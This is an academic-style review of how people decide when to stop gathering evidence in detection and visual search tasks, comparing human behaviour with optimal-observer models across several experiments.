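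Earlier researchers had reached an apparently opposite conclusion by fitting diffusion models with constant thresholds to people's responses. According to Shenoy and Yu, Gomez and colleagues found a higher threshold and a shorter non-decision time in the go/no-go task than in the two-key task. Shenoy and Yu fitted a similar model to their simulated optimal observer's responses and found the same two differences, although the true threshold was lower at the start of the trial. A constant-threshold model can thus give misleading estimates when the real threshold changes. The match was incomplete, because the fitted drift rate was also lower in the simulated go/no-go task, while Gomez and colleagues found similar rates in both tasks. Gomez and colleagues also reported that models without a threshold for "absent" fitted people's data very poorly, which is evidence against a single threshold.

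Testing two of Shenoy and Yu's predictions would help settle the matter. Among fast responses, the share of false alarms should rise with response time, whereas with a constant threshold it would not change. A later deadline should make the bias stronger.

### When the target may appear at any moment

A lookout does not know whether a target will be there from the start. It may appear later, and the task is to notice it soon after it does. Statisticians call this quickest detection. If the target appears at time θ and the observer raises the alarm at time τ, the total risk in errors is

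R = P(τ < θ) + c E[max(τ − θ, 0)].

The first term is the probability of a premature alarm. The second penalizes only the time that passes after the target has appeared, because the observer is supposed to watch the empty scene until then. There is no separate term for misses, because an observer who has not yet noticed the target can keep watching, and a late alarm only adds to the delay.

Let p be the probability that the target has already appeared, and suppose that if it has not, it appears in the next short interval δt with a constant probability α. The lowest expected cost from now on is

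V(p) = min { 1 − p, c p δt + E[V(p′)] }.

This equation does not depend on the time already spent watching, so the best rule is to raise the alarm when p reaches a constant threshold. If α changed over time, for example because targets tend to come at regular intervals, the threshold would generally change too.

The calculation of p differs from the one for a target that is present or absent throughout. In his thesis, Chen derives the update in logarithmic form. In terms of odds, it is

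new odds = LR × (old odds + α) / (1 − α),

where LR is the likelihood ratio of the latest reading. Adding α allows for the possibility that the target has only just appeared.

This addition prevents old evidence of absence from accumulating without limit. Suppose α is 0.1 per look and each reading multiplies or divides the odds by 3. After ten distractor-like readings in a row, the probability that a target has appeared is still 5.6%, and more such readings would not lower it. Three target-like readings then raise it to 88%, and a fourth raises it to 96%. An observer who wrongly assumed any target must have been there from the start would need ten target-like readings to return to even odds.

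Chen tested people in a version of this task with moving dots. At first all the dots moved at random. After an unpredictable delay, which averaged 0.8 seconds, some of them began to move together in one of two directions. The subjects had to report the direction as quickly as possible while keeping premature responses below 20%. In a second task, they only had to report that some dots had begun to move together.

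Chen compared three models of how people might do this:

| Model | How it works |
|---|---|
| Joint | Tracks the probability of each direction and of no common movement, and answers when one direction is probable enough |
| Parallel | Collects evidence about the onset and the direction at the same time, but answers only after detecting the onset |
| Serial | Detects the onset first, then starts collecting evidence about the direction from zero |

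The serial model is wasteful because it discards all the evidence about direction gathered before detection. The joint model, which Chen describes as optimal, is probably only approximately so, because the observer has to track two probabilities, as in a search with two locations, and a separate threshold on each does not necessarily give the exact optimal boundary.

The serial model nevertheless fitted the ten subjects best, and the joint model fitted worst for all but one of them. The joint model has one threshold and the others have two, but it still fitted worse when Chen gave the models more free parameters. The serial model also gave more consistent estimates of sensory quality and motor delay across the two tasks than the parallel model did. People therefore seem to lose some of the available evidence when they have to both detect and identify a target. Chen suggests that a separate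 detector may be worth this loss because it saves energy and can be used in tasks that require only detection. The experiment does not show whether people set their thresholds well, because Chen fitted the thresholds separately for each condition instead of deriving them from the costs.

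## Comparing people with the optimal observer in visual search

An optimal observer is a fair benchmark for a person only if both have the same task, the same evidence and the same penalties. Experimenters choose the task, but they have to measure or infer how well the person sees and how much an error matters to that person.

### Building the benchmark

Researchers start with the statistics of the task: how often a target is present, where it can be, how many distractors there are and how much they differ from the target. The experimenter sets all these quantities, so the optimal observer can use their exact values. Chen sees this as the advantage of laboratory search over search in nature.

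Researchers can measure the noise in the person's senses separately, by marking one location in advance and recording how often the person detects a target there. Alternatively, they can estimate it by choosing the value that makes the calculated observer's search behaviour most like the person's.

The researchers then need an estimate of the non-decision time and a penalty for each kind of error. With these they can calculate the person's excess risk, which is the person's total risk minus the lowest possible total risk.

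In a task with a single location, a drift rate of 4 per second and a penalty of 5 seconds per error, the lowest possible total risk is 0.90 seconds. Suppose a person answers after 1.1 seconds on average, including 0.3 seconds of non-decision time, and makes errors on 8% of trials. This person's total risk is 0.8 + 0.08 × 5 = 1.20 seconds, so the excess risk is 0.30 seconds per trial. If the non-decision time were really 0.4 seconds, the excess would be only 0.20 seconds, because any mistake in estimating non-decision time changes the excess risk by the same amount.

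A person can have excess risk because some of the evidence goes to waste or because the thresholds are in the wrong place. To separate the two, researchers can use an error–time curve, which gives the shortest mean time in which any observer with the same evidence could reach each error rate. In this task, the shortest mean time for an error rate of 8% is 0.51 seconds. The table compares the person in the example, the "wasteful" observer, with a "hasty" one who uses all the evidence but stops at log odds of ±1.5:

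| | Best observer | Wasteful observer | Hasty observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 0.59 s | 0.80 s | 0.24 s |
| Error rate | 6.4% | 8% | 18% |
| Total risk | 0.90 s | 1.20 s | 1.15 s |
| Excess risk from wasted evidence | 0 | 0.29 s | 0 |
| Excess risk from misplaced thresholds | 0 | 0.01 s | 0.25 s |

The hasty observer is exactly on the curve, so nobody with the same evidence could be as accurate in less time. With this penalty for errors, though, looking longer would lower the total risk.

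In their 2014 paper, Chen and Perona call an observer optimal if no other observer with the same error rate is faster on average. By this definition, the hasty observer is optimal. Researchers can apply the definition without knowing the costs, but for the same reason they can't use it to judge whether the thresholds suit those costs.

### Prices inferred from behaviour

Every point on the error–time curve is the best one for some error price. Rearranging the equation for the best threshold A gives that price:

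η = (e^A − e^(−A) + 2A) / m.

The hasty observer's thresholds would be optimal if the penalty for an error were equivalent to 1.8 seconds. If the experimenter never set a penalty, a researcher who infers it from the behaviour will arrive at this value and conclude that the thresholds are optimal. The researcher would also judge any other threshold above zero to be optimal.

If the drift rate is also unknown, wasted evidence can't be detected either. The wasteful observer takes 0.8 seconds and makes errors on 8% of trials, but so does an optimal observer with a lower drift rate of 2.6 per second and an error penalty of 6.4 seconds. When the drift rate and penalty are both free, every combination of a mean decision time and an error rate below 50% matches some optimal observer. Allowing different penalties for misses and false alarms doesn't help, because any pair of thresholds on either side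 of zero is optimal for some pair of penalties.

Stengård and van den Berg report a more general form of this objection. Many researchers have found that optimal models account well for perceptual judgments, including those in visual search, but critics say these models are often too flexible to explain much.

Zhang, Khvostov and Leber (2026), in *Visual search demands modulate effort investment in optimal strategies*, note that people's search strategies are often surprisingly poor, and that one proposed reason is that better strategies take more mental effort. Adding a term for effort to the total risk could make many of these strategies optimal. But without an independent measure of effort, the added term would only redescribe the behaviour.

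Experimenters can reduce the problem by using a points scheme to set the penalties for errors and time. If they also measure the sensory noise and the non-decision time separately, they can calculate the optimal observer's behaviour without fitting any parameters. Even then, a participant who mainly wants to go home early gives time more weight than the instructions specify.

Testing the same person in several conditions helps even when we don't know how that person weighs errors against time. Suppose the drift rate is 4 per second in one block of trials and 2 in another, and the rewards stay the same. If an error counts as much as 5 seconds of time, the best observer's error rate rises from 6.4% in the easier block to 13.5% in the harder one, as in the earlier example. A person who keeps the error rate at 6.4% in both blocks is optimal in the easier block if an error counts as much as 5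 seconds, but in the harder block only if it counts as much as 10. A researcher who lets this value differ between blocks would call both choices optimal, but no single value fits both.

The person's excess risk in the harder block is only 0.14 seconds, or about 10% of the lowest possible risk, even though the error rate is less than half the optimal one. The total risk changes slowly near its minimum, so a person can have a small excess risk with thresholds far from the best ones. To find out how people choose their thresholds, researchers therefore also have to look at how error rates and times change between conditions.

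Parameters that describe the person, such as sensory noise and non-decision time, should not depend on the condition. Researchers can therefore estimate them in one set of conditions and use them to predict behaviour in another. A model that fitted the first set well only because it was flexible is likely to predict the second set poorly.

### Chen and Perona's search experiments

Chen and Perona combined several of these methods in their 2015 study, which Chen's thesis describes in detail. Nine people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while searching displays like the one described at the start, with bars that could appear at 12 locations. They had to answer as quickly as possible and received rewards for accuracy, but the experimenters did not specify how many seconds an error was worth.

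The difficulty depended on the set size and on the difference in orientation between target and distractors. The experimenters varied these in three designs:

| Design | Orientation difference | Set size | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20°, 30° or 45°, constant within a block | 3, 6 or 12, constant within a block | 180 in each of nine blocks |
| Mixed orientation | 20°, 30° or 45°, changing at random between trials | Always 12 | 440 per condition |
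| Mixed set size | Always 30° | 3, 6 or 12, changing at random between trials | 440 per condition |

In the blocked design, subjects could learn what kind of display to expect and adjust their thresholds to it. In the mixed designs they could not, because they didn't know the difficulty until the bars appeared. (The thesis numbers the two mixed experiments inconsistently, so it is safer to identify them by design. It also gives two accounts of the mixed-orientation design. In the main text the target's orientation changes between trials, and in the appendix the common orientation of the distractors does.)

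The calculated observer gets its evidence from simulated nerve cells rather than from the image itself. The cells are modelled on those in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each location has 16 cells with different preferred orientations. A cell fires electrical pulses, called spikes, at random moments, and fires more often when the bar is close to its preferred orientation. Chen and Perona fixed the lowest firing rate at one spike per second and took the range of orientations to which a cell responds from measurements in monkeys. They left the highest firing rate as a free parameter.

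This one parameter determines the quality of the evidence in every condition. Bars that differ by 45° activate largely different cells, while bars that differ by 20° activate many of the same ones, so the model implies how much harder the smaller difference should be. The observer combines the evidence from all locations by applying the SPRT to S, which is close to, but not exactly, the best rule for such displays.

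Five parameters describe a subject in a single condition: the highest firing rate, the two thresholds, and the mean and variance of the non-decision time. Chen and Perona treated them differently in the two kinds of design:

| Parameter | Blocked design | Prediction of the mixed designs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest firing rate | Fitted once for all nine blocks | Carried over from the blocked design |
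| Mean and variance of non-decision time | Fitted once for all nine blocks | Carried over from the blocked design |
| Thresholds for "present" and "absent" | Fitted separately for each block | One new pair for each experiment |

With these parameters, the model reproduced each subject's error rates and the whole distribution of response times in the blocked design. Chen and Perona also fitted all five parameters directly to each mixed experiment and again got good results. In a more demanding test, they kept the three parameters from the blocked design and fitted only two thresholds to each mixed experiment. The model still predicted the subjects' median response times and error rates well. Chen concludes that the parameters probably refer to real characteristics of each person. He shows the agreement in plots but gives no numerical measure of it.

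Carrying the parameters over makes sense only if people see and respond in much the same way when conditions are mixed. In a broader comparison from 2025, Wolfe and his co-authors ran five experiments and found that mixing four search tasks did not qualitatively change how people searched, which supports this assumption.

### What the good fits test

The fits test how people use evidence. In the blocked design, the model had to reproduce two error rates and two distributions of response times in each of nine blocks. It had two thresholds for each block but the same firing rate and delay throughout, so it could not have fitted every possible pattern of results. For example, if people had checked the bars one at a time, or combined the evidence from 12 locations much less efficiently than from 3, a single firing rate would probably not have fitted all the set sizes.

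Chen reports a more specific test of the same kind, in which the set size changes between trials. An observer who infers the set size from each display should take longer when there are more bars but make errors at about the same rate. If the observer instead assumes an average set size on every trial, the error rate should depend strongly on the number of bars, and the response time on target displays should hardly change. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, people's response times rose with the set size and their error rates changed little. Chen takes this as evidence that people estimate how cluttered a display is while they search it. Neither observer had been fitted to these data, so the comparison concerns only the direction of the effects.

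The fits do not test whether people choose good thresholds. If someone had answered much too early in every block, the model would have assigned them low thresholds and fit their data just as well as an optimal observer's. Subjects made more errors in some blocks than in others, but this is no evidence either way, because an optimal observer with constant penalties for errors and time also makes more errors when the evidence is weaker.

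Nor can the fits detect waste that affects all conditions equally. A person who lost half of the evidence everywhere would simply have received a lower firing rate. Chen acknowledges this and writes that nobody can assess optimality without physiological measurements from the subjects themselves. (He adds that the model may overestimate the quality of the signal, but if people waste evidence, the fitted value is too low.)

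Instead of such measurements, he compares the fitted firing rate with recordings from the cortex of monkeys. The highest rate fitted to the subjects was about 17 spikes per second. The monkeys' cells reach 30 to 70, and each location may have hundreds of them instead of 16. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that people use only a small part of the available signal.

Chen replies that real cells are correlated, so a large population carries less information than the same number of independent cells. He imagines making a new cell from every possible group of three among the 16 model cells by adding up their spikes. This gives 560 cells with a highest rate of 51 spikes per second and an average correlation of 0.19, close to the 0.17 measured in monkeys. These cells have realistic firing rates and correlations but contain no more information than the original 16. The calculation shows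 that people could be using all the evidence they have, but not that they are, because populations with similar rates and correlations can carry very different amounts of information.

Chen and Perona also compared speed and accuracy directly, by plotting error rate against median response time at each set size in the mixed set-size design for five subjects with similar fitted parameters. They added the curve calculated for the optimal observer, using the firing rate estimated from the subjects' own behaviour, so the comparison could not have revealed a general loss of evidence.

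Even a perfect fit would not show which near-optimal rule people follow, because the SPRT on S and the scaled tests behave very similarly when all locations are equally clear. Chen suggests testing people with displays in which some locations provide much better evidence than others.

### One set of prices for all nine blocks

Chen and Perona did make one direct test of the thresholds. Instead of fitting two thresholds to each block, they assumed that a subject had the same two error prices throughout, one for misses and one for false alarms. For each block, they then calculated the thresholds that minimize the total risk at these prices. This reduced the number of free parameters per subject from 21 to 5:

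| | Separate thresholds | Common prices |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 18 | 0 (calculated) |
| Error prices | 0 | 2 |
| Highest firing rate | 1 | 1 |
| Non-decision time | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 5 |

For some subjects, the model with common prices fitted much worse. This is the study's most informative result about the theory of total risk, because here the theory had to predict the thresholds.

In the abstract of their 2015 article, Chen and Perona list the two error costs among the model's five free parameters. Fitting these costs to a single block is equivalent to fitting two thresholds. The claim that the same two costs fit all nine blocks is much stronger, and it did not hold for everyone.

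Chen explains the poor fits by saying that the error costs varied somewhat from block to block. This may be true, since subjects might have become more careful after a series of mistakes, or more impatient in a long and difficult block. But if each block can have its own two error costs, the model again has 18 free numbers for the thresholds and can no longer fail to fit. The data are also compatible with constant error costs and badly chosen thresholds. The model may also be wrong about how much weaker the evidence is in the harder blocks, in which case the calculated thresholds would be wrong even for a subject who chose optimally.

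Some variation in the prices could be rational, because the reward rate is lower in a difficult block, and so is the best price of time. In the earlier example with 2 seconds of delays per trial, the best error price is 2.7 seconds at a drift rate of 4 and would be 3.3 seconds at a drift rate of 1. But each block had a fixed number of trials, which weakens this explanation, because faster answers would not have given the subjects more opportunities to earn.

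Sampling error could also explain part of the apparent variation between blocks. A subject whose true error rate is 10% will often have an observed rate between 8% and 12% in a block of 180 trials. By the single-location formula, the price inferred from an error rate of 8% is almost one and a half times the price inferred from 12%. A model with 18 free thresholds can fit chance variation that a model with two prices cannot, and a model with fewer parameters always fits at least slightly worse than a more general version of itself. Chen calls the loss of fit marked but does not report its size, the number of subjects concerned or a statistical test that accounts for the 16 extra parameters.

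For the remaining subjects, two penalties were apparently enough to account for the thresholds in all nine blocks reasonably well. This supports the theory, although the penalties were inferred rather than imposed.

### People who did better than "optimal"

Zhang and Geisler avoided having to infer time costs by fixing the viewing time at 250 milliseconds. Their experiment is a stricter test of how people use evidence because they measured sensitivity separately, but it doesn't test when people stop searching. Subjects answered correctly on 84% of trials when a cue marked the only relevant patch and on 70% when they had to search all 19 patches.

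This decline was slightly smaller than Zhang and Geisler had calculated for an optimal observer with the measured sensitivities. An optimal observer makes the best possible use of its evidence, so people must have had better evidence than the calculated observer did. Zhang and Geisler attribute this to noise that is partly common to all locations. Suppose that a momentary change in the state of the visual system raises the response to every patch by the same amount. On a cued trial, a person who considers only the marked patch cannot distinguish this rise from a faint target. In search, all 19 responses rise together, which a target can't cause because at most one patch contains a target. Comparing the patches removes the common part of the noise.

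Common noise therefore lowers the sensitivity that researchers measure on cued trials but does little harm in search. If r is the share of the noise variance that is common to all locations, the effective sensitivity in search is

d′ / √(1 − r).

With r = 0.45, the share that Zhang and Geisler estimated, d′ in search is about 1.35 times the cued value, so the average d′ of 2.17 on cued trials would correspond to about 2.9 in search. The calculated observer's d′ was 2.17 because the calculation assumed that all the noise was independent.

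Zhang and Geisler call this explanation plausible but not proven, since they inferred the common noise from the same search results it is meant to explain. The explanation also holds only if people make poor use of the other patches on cued trials. An ideal observer would have used those patches, which were also on the screen, to estimate the common noise and subtract it.

Chen and Perona could not have made a discovery of this kind because they estimated sensory quality from search behaviour. Unexpectedly good searching would only have raised their estimate of the firing rate. When sensory quality is measured independently, people can outperform the benchmark, and if they do, one of its assumptions must be wrong.

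The subjects fell short of ideal at the centre of their gaze, where they were worse at detecting targets during search than the cued trials predicted. Zhang and Geisler call this foveal neglect, after the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision. They suggest that the brain can increase sensitivity only by a limited total amount. Because so many nerve cells serve the fovea, this capacity covers a larger area when used elsewhere. The neglect had little effect on overall accuracy because the centre was only one of 19 locations.

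Zhang and Geisler doubt that people achieve near-optimal accuracy by knowing how well they see at each location and weighting the evidence accordingly, as the optimal rule requires. People would have to learn 19 sensitivities, and under natural conditions these change with every eye movement. In simulations, an observer who assumed the same sensitivity everywhere was almost as accurate as the optimal one, even when the true sensitivities varied at random from trial to trial.

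With such shortcuts, the simulated observer was less accurate when it ignored regions where a target could appear and be visible, or gave weight to regions where it could not. It also needed a reasonably good estimate of how often a target was absent. Very different rules that avoid these errors give almost the same overall accuracy, so a person's high accuracy is weak evidence of which rule they use.

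The pattern of errors is more informative. Zhang and Geisler counted people's misses, false alarms and clicks on the wrong patch separately for the centre, the surrounding ring of patches and the outer patches. A model that combined a simple rule, foveal neglect and common noise predicted these counts far better than the optimal observer with independent noise, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters.

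### When the eyes can move

People could not move their eyes in any of these experiments, but in everyday search they move them up to three times a second. The observer must then also decide where to look next, which Chen and Perona left out because it makes the optimal rule too hard to compute. The best-known ideal searcher that moves its eyes, by Najemnik and Geisler (2005), minimizes the number of eye movements needed to find the target. It sometimes looks between several likely locations instead of at the most likely one, because a point between them may provide more information. Najemnik and Geisler found that people's overall performance agreed qualitatively with this searcher's, but Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, found that people clearly failed to choose the best eye movements in a simpler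 task. People saw three squares in a row and could make one eye movement, after which a small dot appeared in the left or right square. They earned money for reporting correctly whether the dot was near the top or the bottom. The best strategy is to look at the middle square when the squares are close together, because both ends are visible from there, and to look at one of the end squares when they are far apart. Morvan and Maloney had measured how each person's accuracy fell with distance from the centre of gaze, so they could calculate when that person should switch. Nobody changed strategy when the distance between the squares changed or, in a second experiment, when their size changed.

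*Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* (Zhou and Yu, 2021) found a milder departure from the ideal in a longer search with many eye movements. Zhou and Yu measured how quickly a target becomes detectable in different parts of the visual field and compared people's eye movements with those of several model searchers. The searchers that chose each new location optimally, with unlimited memory, made more long eye movements than people did. A modified searcher matched people better. It was biased toward short movements, did not always land exactly where it aimed, and its memory held only about the last eight places it had looked. It still found targets efficiently. Zhou and Yu suggest that people may accept a slightly worse search to avoid the drawbacks of long eye movements, which take more time, are less accurate and disrupt vision for longer. The ideal searchers in the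 comparison were not subject to these drawbacks.

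## Whether people adjust when errors or time cost more

Chen and Perona did not tell the subjects in their search experiments how many seconds an error was worth, so they had to infer this from the same behaviour they wanted to explain. A more direct test is to set the penalties for errors and time, change the conditions, and see whether people stop searching at different times and answer differently.

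### Listeners who chose how often to listen

Swets and Birdsall penalized both errors and time in an early hearing experiment. Six high-school students listened for a faint tone in continuous noise. Each trial had up to ten listening intervals, and the tone came in all of them or in none. After each interval, the student could answer "yes", answer "no" or keep listening. A right answer earned 30 points, a wrong one lost 30, and each interval took away one point, so giving a wrong answer instead of a right one lowered the score as much as 60 more intervals would.

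The points counted towards a cash bonus of about a dollar per session. Swets and Birdsall played all ten intervals on every trial, even if the student had already answered. Answering early therefore saved points but did not shorten the session.

Three of the students had practised by answering "yes" or "no" after a single interval. When half the trials contained a tone, they listened to 4.1 intervals on average. The other three had practised by rating the likelihood of a tone on a four-point scale, and they listened to 3.2. Both groups reached a d′ of about 2.8. If the number of intervals had been fixed in advance, the first group would have needed about 10 to do as well, and the second about 5.5. Choosing when to stop therefore saved roughly half the listening, as the theory of the SPRT predicts.

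The groups differed because they combined the intervals differently. In a separate condition with six intervals on every trial, the rating group's d′ grew as the square root of the number of intervals, as it does for an observer who multiplies likelihood ratios, while the other group's d′ grew more slowly. Swets and Birdsall suggest that students in the slower-growing group reduced each interval to a "yes" or a "no" before combining the intervals, which discards information.

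The study did not calculate how close the students came to the best possible score, but the point values allow a rough estimate. A typical d′ for one interval was 1.2. According to the formulas for continuous evidence, adjusted for the limit of ten intervals, a near-optimal listener with that d′ would use about 4.5 intervals, make errors on about 4% of trials and earn about 23 points per trial. A d′ of 2.8 implies errors on about 8% of trials if the listener has no bias, so the rating group earned about 22 points per trial and the other group about 21. Both groups stopped too early, and the second also wasted evidence, but both still earned more than 90% of the maximum.

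The prices stayed the same throughout the experiment. What changed was the prior, which should make people answer sooner when the more common answer is right and later when it is wrong. The table shows the average number of intervals before each answer:

| Trials with a tone | Yes–no group: before "yes" | Yes–no group: before "no" | Rating group: before "yes" | Rating group: before "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
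| 25% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

Most of the changes are in the right direction. However, when the priors were even, the students took about one interval longer to say "no" than "yes", and the two answers took equally long only when tones were rare. The students behaved as if they started each trial leaning towards "yes". (One student in the rating group left before the sessions with unequal priors.)

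Swets and Birdsall also worked out the thresholds from how often each answer was right after each number of intervals. The two thresholds began to converge after the third to fifth interval. The optimal thresholds stay almost constant until near the ten-interval limit, so the students seem to have relaxed their standards early. There were too few trials to establish this for any one student.

### How far people move the cut-off

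When viewing time is fixed, researchers can calculate exactly how far people should move their cut-off after a change in the prior or reward. People usually move it in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism.

Ackermann and Landy examined why. Their subjects reported which of two places held a faint target, rather than whether a target was present, but unequal priors or rewards should shift the cut-off in the same way in both tasks. The subjects divided their answers between the two places more evenly than would have earned them the most money.

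One possible reason is that people misjudge probabilities and do not value money in proportion to its amount. Ackermann and Landy measured these distortions by having each subject choose between lotteries, then recalculated the subject's best cut-off to account for them. The subjects' actual cut-offs were not close to this one either. A better predictor of their choices was how steeply the expected gain rose as the cut-off began to move away from the neutral point, especially when the gain was calculated with each subject's own distortions. People apparently move the cut-off further when the first step away from neutral seems to bring a larger gain.

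Such a strategy loses little, because most of the benefit comes from the first part of the move. In the single-bar example with π = 0.2 and equal costs, an observer makes errors on 23% of trials with the neutral cut-off and 15% with the best one. Moving the cut-off only halfway reduces errors to 17%, which achieves almost four-fifths of the possible improvement.

Conservatism also appears in large experiments. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) tested about 200 people in each of four conditions in which rewards or expectations favoured one answer. In every condition, people shifted their cut-offs, but by less than would have maximized their reward.

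The shortfall also depends on the quality of the evidence. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025), people's cut-offs were further from the optimum when stimulus contrast was lower, and autism made no difference to this. Part of this effect may arise because the best shift on the scale of the reading is the log of the cut-off ratio divided by d′, which makes it three times as large for a d′ of 0.5 as for a d′ of 1.5. Someone who always shifted by the same amount would therefore fall further short when the evidence was weak.

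### Hidden deadlines

To test whether people adjust when time becomes more valuable, Kira and colleagues changed its value without telling them. Four people watched moving dots and looked towards a mark on the left or right to report the direction. The proportion of dots that moved together varied at random between trials, from none to about half. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one. The participants had to earn as many points per minute as they could, and saw their recent rate after each trial. The points had no cash value. Some participants volunteered, and others received a fixed hourly wage.

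Participants practised until their earning rate was stable, then completed ten more sessions. For the next twenty sessions, Kira and colleagues secretly added deadlines to a random half of the trials. A participant who missed a deadline lost the trial and had to start another. This looked the same as when a trial ended because the participant had blinked or looked away, which also happened occasionally. The researchers based the deadlines on each person's earlier response times, so that someone who kept responding as before would miss the deadline on about 10% of trials.

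All four people became faster. Kira and colleagues compared only trials without a deadline, since a deadline removes the slowest responses. On these trials, response times fell by 34% on average when no dots moved together, but only by 9% when the motion was strongest. Accuracy fell slightly. Fewer than 5% of trials ended at a deadline, instead of the expected 10%.

Speeding up mainly on the hardest trials makes sense, because people were close to guessing on those and had little accuracy to lose. Lowering the thresholds also produces this pattern, since strong evidence reaches even a high threshold quickly.

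Kira and colleagues then estimated the thresholds without assuming a particular shape. For a given drift rate, the height of the thresholds at each moment determines how many trials end at that moment, so they worked forward in half-millisecond steps, setting the thresholds at each step so that the model ended as many trials as the person did. The estimated thresholds fell during the trial in both phases, but they were lower and fell more steeply after the deadlines began. This change explained nearly all of the increase in speed. Better attention would not explain it, because less noise in the evidence would have slowed responses when there was no motion to detect.

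The adjustment was quick. Three of the participants responded 15–40% faster in the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. People were fastest just after a cancellation and then gradually slowed. When the deadlines stopped, three of the four became slower, but not as slow as at the start.

The researchers also calculated the thresholds that would have given each person the most points per minute. The participants' own thresholds yielded 99.2% of this maximum on average, both before and after the change. Three of the four participants would have earned less if they had kept their old thresholds.

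Because the benchmark used each participant's own fitted drift rate, this figure measures only how well people placed their thresholds, not whether they wasted evidence. It is also easy to score highly on this measure. All four people earned nearly the maximum, even though their actual thresholds had clearly different shapes and their calculated thresholds were similar.

### Thresholds that the experimenter can see

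Kira and colleagues had to infer the thresholds because they could not observe the evidence a participant had accumulated. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) showed the accumulated evidence on the screen. A cartoon pigeon starts in the middle and takes a random step five times a second, with a slight tendency towards a pile of seeds on the left or on the right. The participant presses a key at any time to say which pile the pigeon is heading for. The pigeon's position is the total evidence so far, and its distance from the middle when the participant decides is the threshold. The researchers only had to correct for the delay between the decision and the key press, and for the pigeon's movement in separate steps.

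Three groups of 60 people did versions of this task online. Each block ended after 600 steps. Every trial used one step at the start and one for each move of the pigeon, so waiting on one trial left fewer steps for others.

In the first group, the penalty for an error changed between blocks. A right answer always earned one coin:

| Block | Penalty for an error | Best threshold | What participants did |
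|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Low, since quick guesses pay | – |
| 2 | 4 coins | About 0.4 of the way to the edge, with little loss for a range of other values | Raised the threshold by 0.08 (median) |
| 3 | 30 steps | Makes little difference | No consistent change |

People therefore adjusted their thresholds to the penalty only when there was enough to gain from doing so. Participants whose thresholds were higher than others' in one block also tended to have higher thresholds in the next.

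People also adjusted their thresholds when the quality of the evidence changed predictably. When the pigeon's tendency towards one side was weaker for a whole block, they waited for it to move further, which is sensible because the same distance is then weaker evidence. If the tendency is a third as strong and the random movements are the same, the pigeon must move three times as far to give the same log odds.

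When the tendency varied at random between strong and weak across trials, people used about the same threshold for both. Kalburge and colleagues compare this with an observer who quickly recognizes the type of trial and sets a higher threshold for the strong tendency, because extra steps taken for accuracy are more productive there. This benchmark is demanding because the random movements were as large as the strong tendency and three times as large as the weak one, so the type of trial is hard to recognize after a few steps.

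With the two tendencies used in this block, the probability that a pigeon 0.3 of the way to the edge is heading for the seeds on that side is about 90% after two steps, but only about 80% after ten. People who always stopped at the same distance therefore accepted less certainty on longer trials, as they should under the theory for unknown difficulty, though perhaps without intending to.

For the third group, the tendency became stronger or weaker in the middle of each trial, and a progress bar showed when. After the change, people were more likely to raise their threshold if raising it would earn them more, and likewise for lowering it. The correlations were weak, at 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse. In the reviews published with the eLife version of the paper by Kalburge and colleagues, the reviewers describe these data as very noisy. They also note that the comparison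 with the optimum was mainly qualitative and that the study did not rule out other stopping rules, such as one based only on the pigeon's latest movements.

### From left or right to present or absent

The dots task and the pigeon task both require a choice between left and right. Detection has the same mathematical structure if there is one possible location and the strength of the evidence is known, with two hypotheses, one running total and two thresholds. It is therefore reasonable to expect that people can also lower their thresholds in a detection task when time is penalized more heavily, and raise them when errors are.

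Other parts of the detection problem are missing from these experiments. Left and right are mirror images with the same penalty, so one number describes both thresholds. In detection, a miss can be much worse than a false alarm, and the observer has to set two different thresholds. If the strength of the target is unknown, this uncertainty affects only the displays that contain one, so the best thresholds need not fall at the same rate. With several locations, a single total is no longer enough. Of the experiments described here in which people chose when to stop, only Swets and Birdsall's was a detection task. It found an asymmetry between "yes" and "no", which is a reason not to assume that people treat the two answers alike.

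### Constant or falling thresholds

Kira and colleagues found falling thresholds, but constant thresholds fit many other data sets better. Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, made the first large comparison, using data from people and monkeys in three kinds of task. Constant thresholds fit better overall, although the result depended on the task and on how much the subjects had practiced. Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith (2016), in *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model*, compared the two kinds of model on four new experiments in which people judged numbers of objects and two older ones in which people viewed moving dots. Constant thresholds again did better generally, on a standard score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

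In *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds* (2015), Bornstein and Shvartsman object that the first comparison's main analysis let the thresholds fall only along a curve of one fixed shape, even though the optimal shape varies between tasks. They also argue that the score may have penalized the falling thresholds too heavily, because some of the extra parameters may have barely improved the fit.

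Bornstein and Shvartsman also point out that the successful model with constant thresholds is not Wald's test. Its drift rate and starting point vary at random from trial to trial. This variation is necessary to fit real response times, but it means the model is no longer optimal. So when a model with constant thresholds does better in such a comparison, that is not evidence that people are optimal.

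The additions matter because they can produce the same pattern as a falling threshold. If the drift rate varies between trials that look equally difficult to the experimenter, slow answers are less accurate even if the threshold is constant, just as they are when easy and hard trials are mixed. A model with falling thresholds can also fit better when the true thresholds are constant. This happened in simulations for *Vision for the blind* (2020), in which the quality of the evidence changed during the trial, unless the models also allowed the non-decision time to vary from trial to trial.

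This leaves some doubt about the thresholds that Kira and colleagues estimated. Slow answers were less accurate than fast ones at the same motion strength, which they take as a sign of a falling threshold. Random variation in drift rate could also have explained this, but their model didn't include it. The change between the two phases is harder to explain that way, because hidden deadlines give people a reason to lower their thresholds but no obvious reason to see the dots differently.

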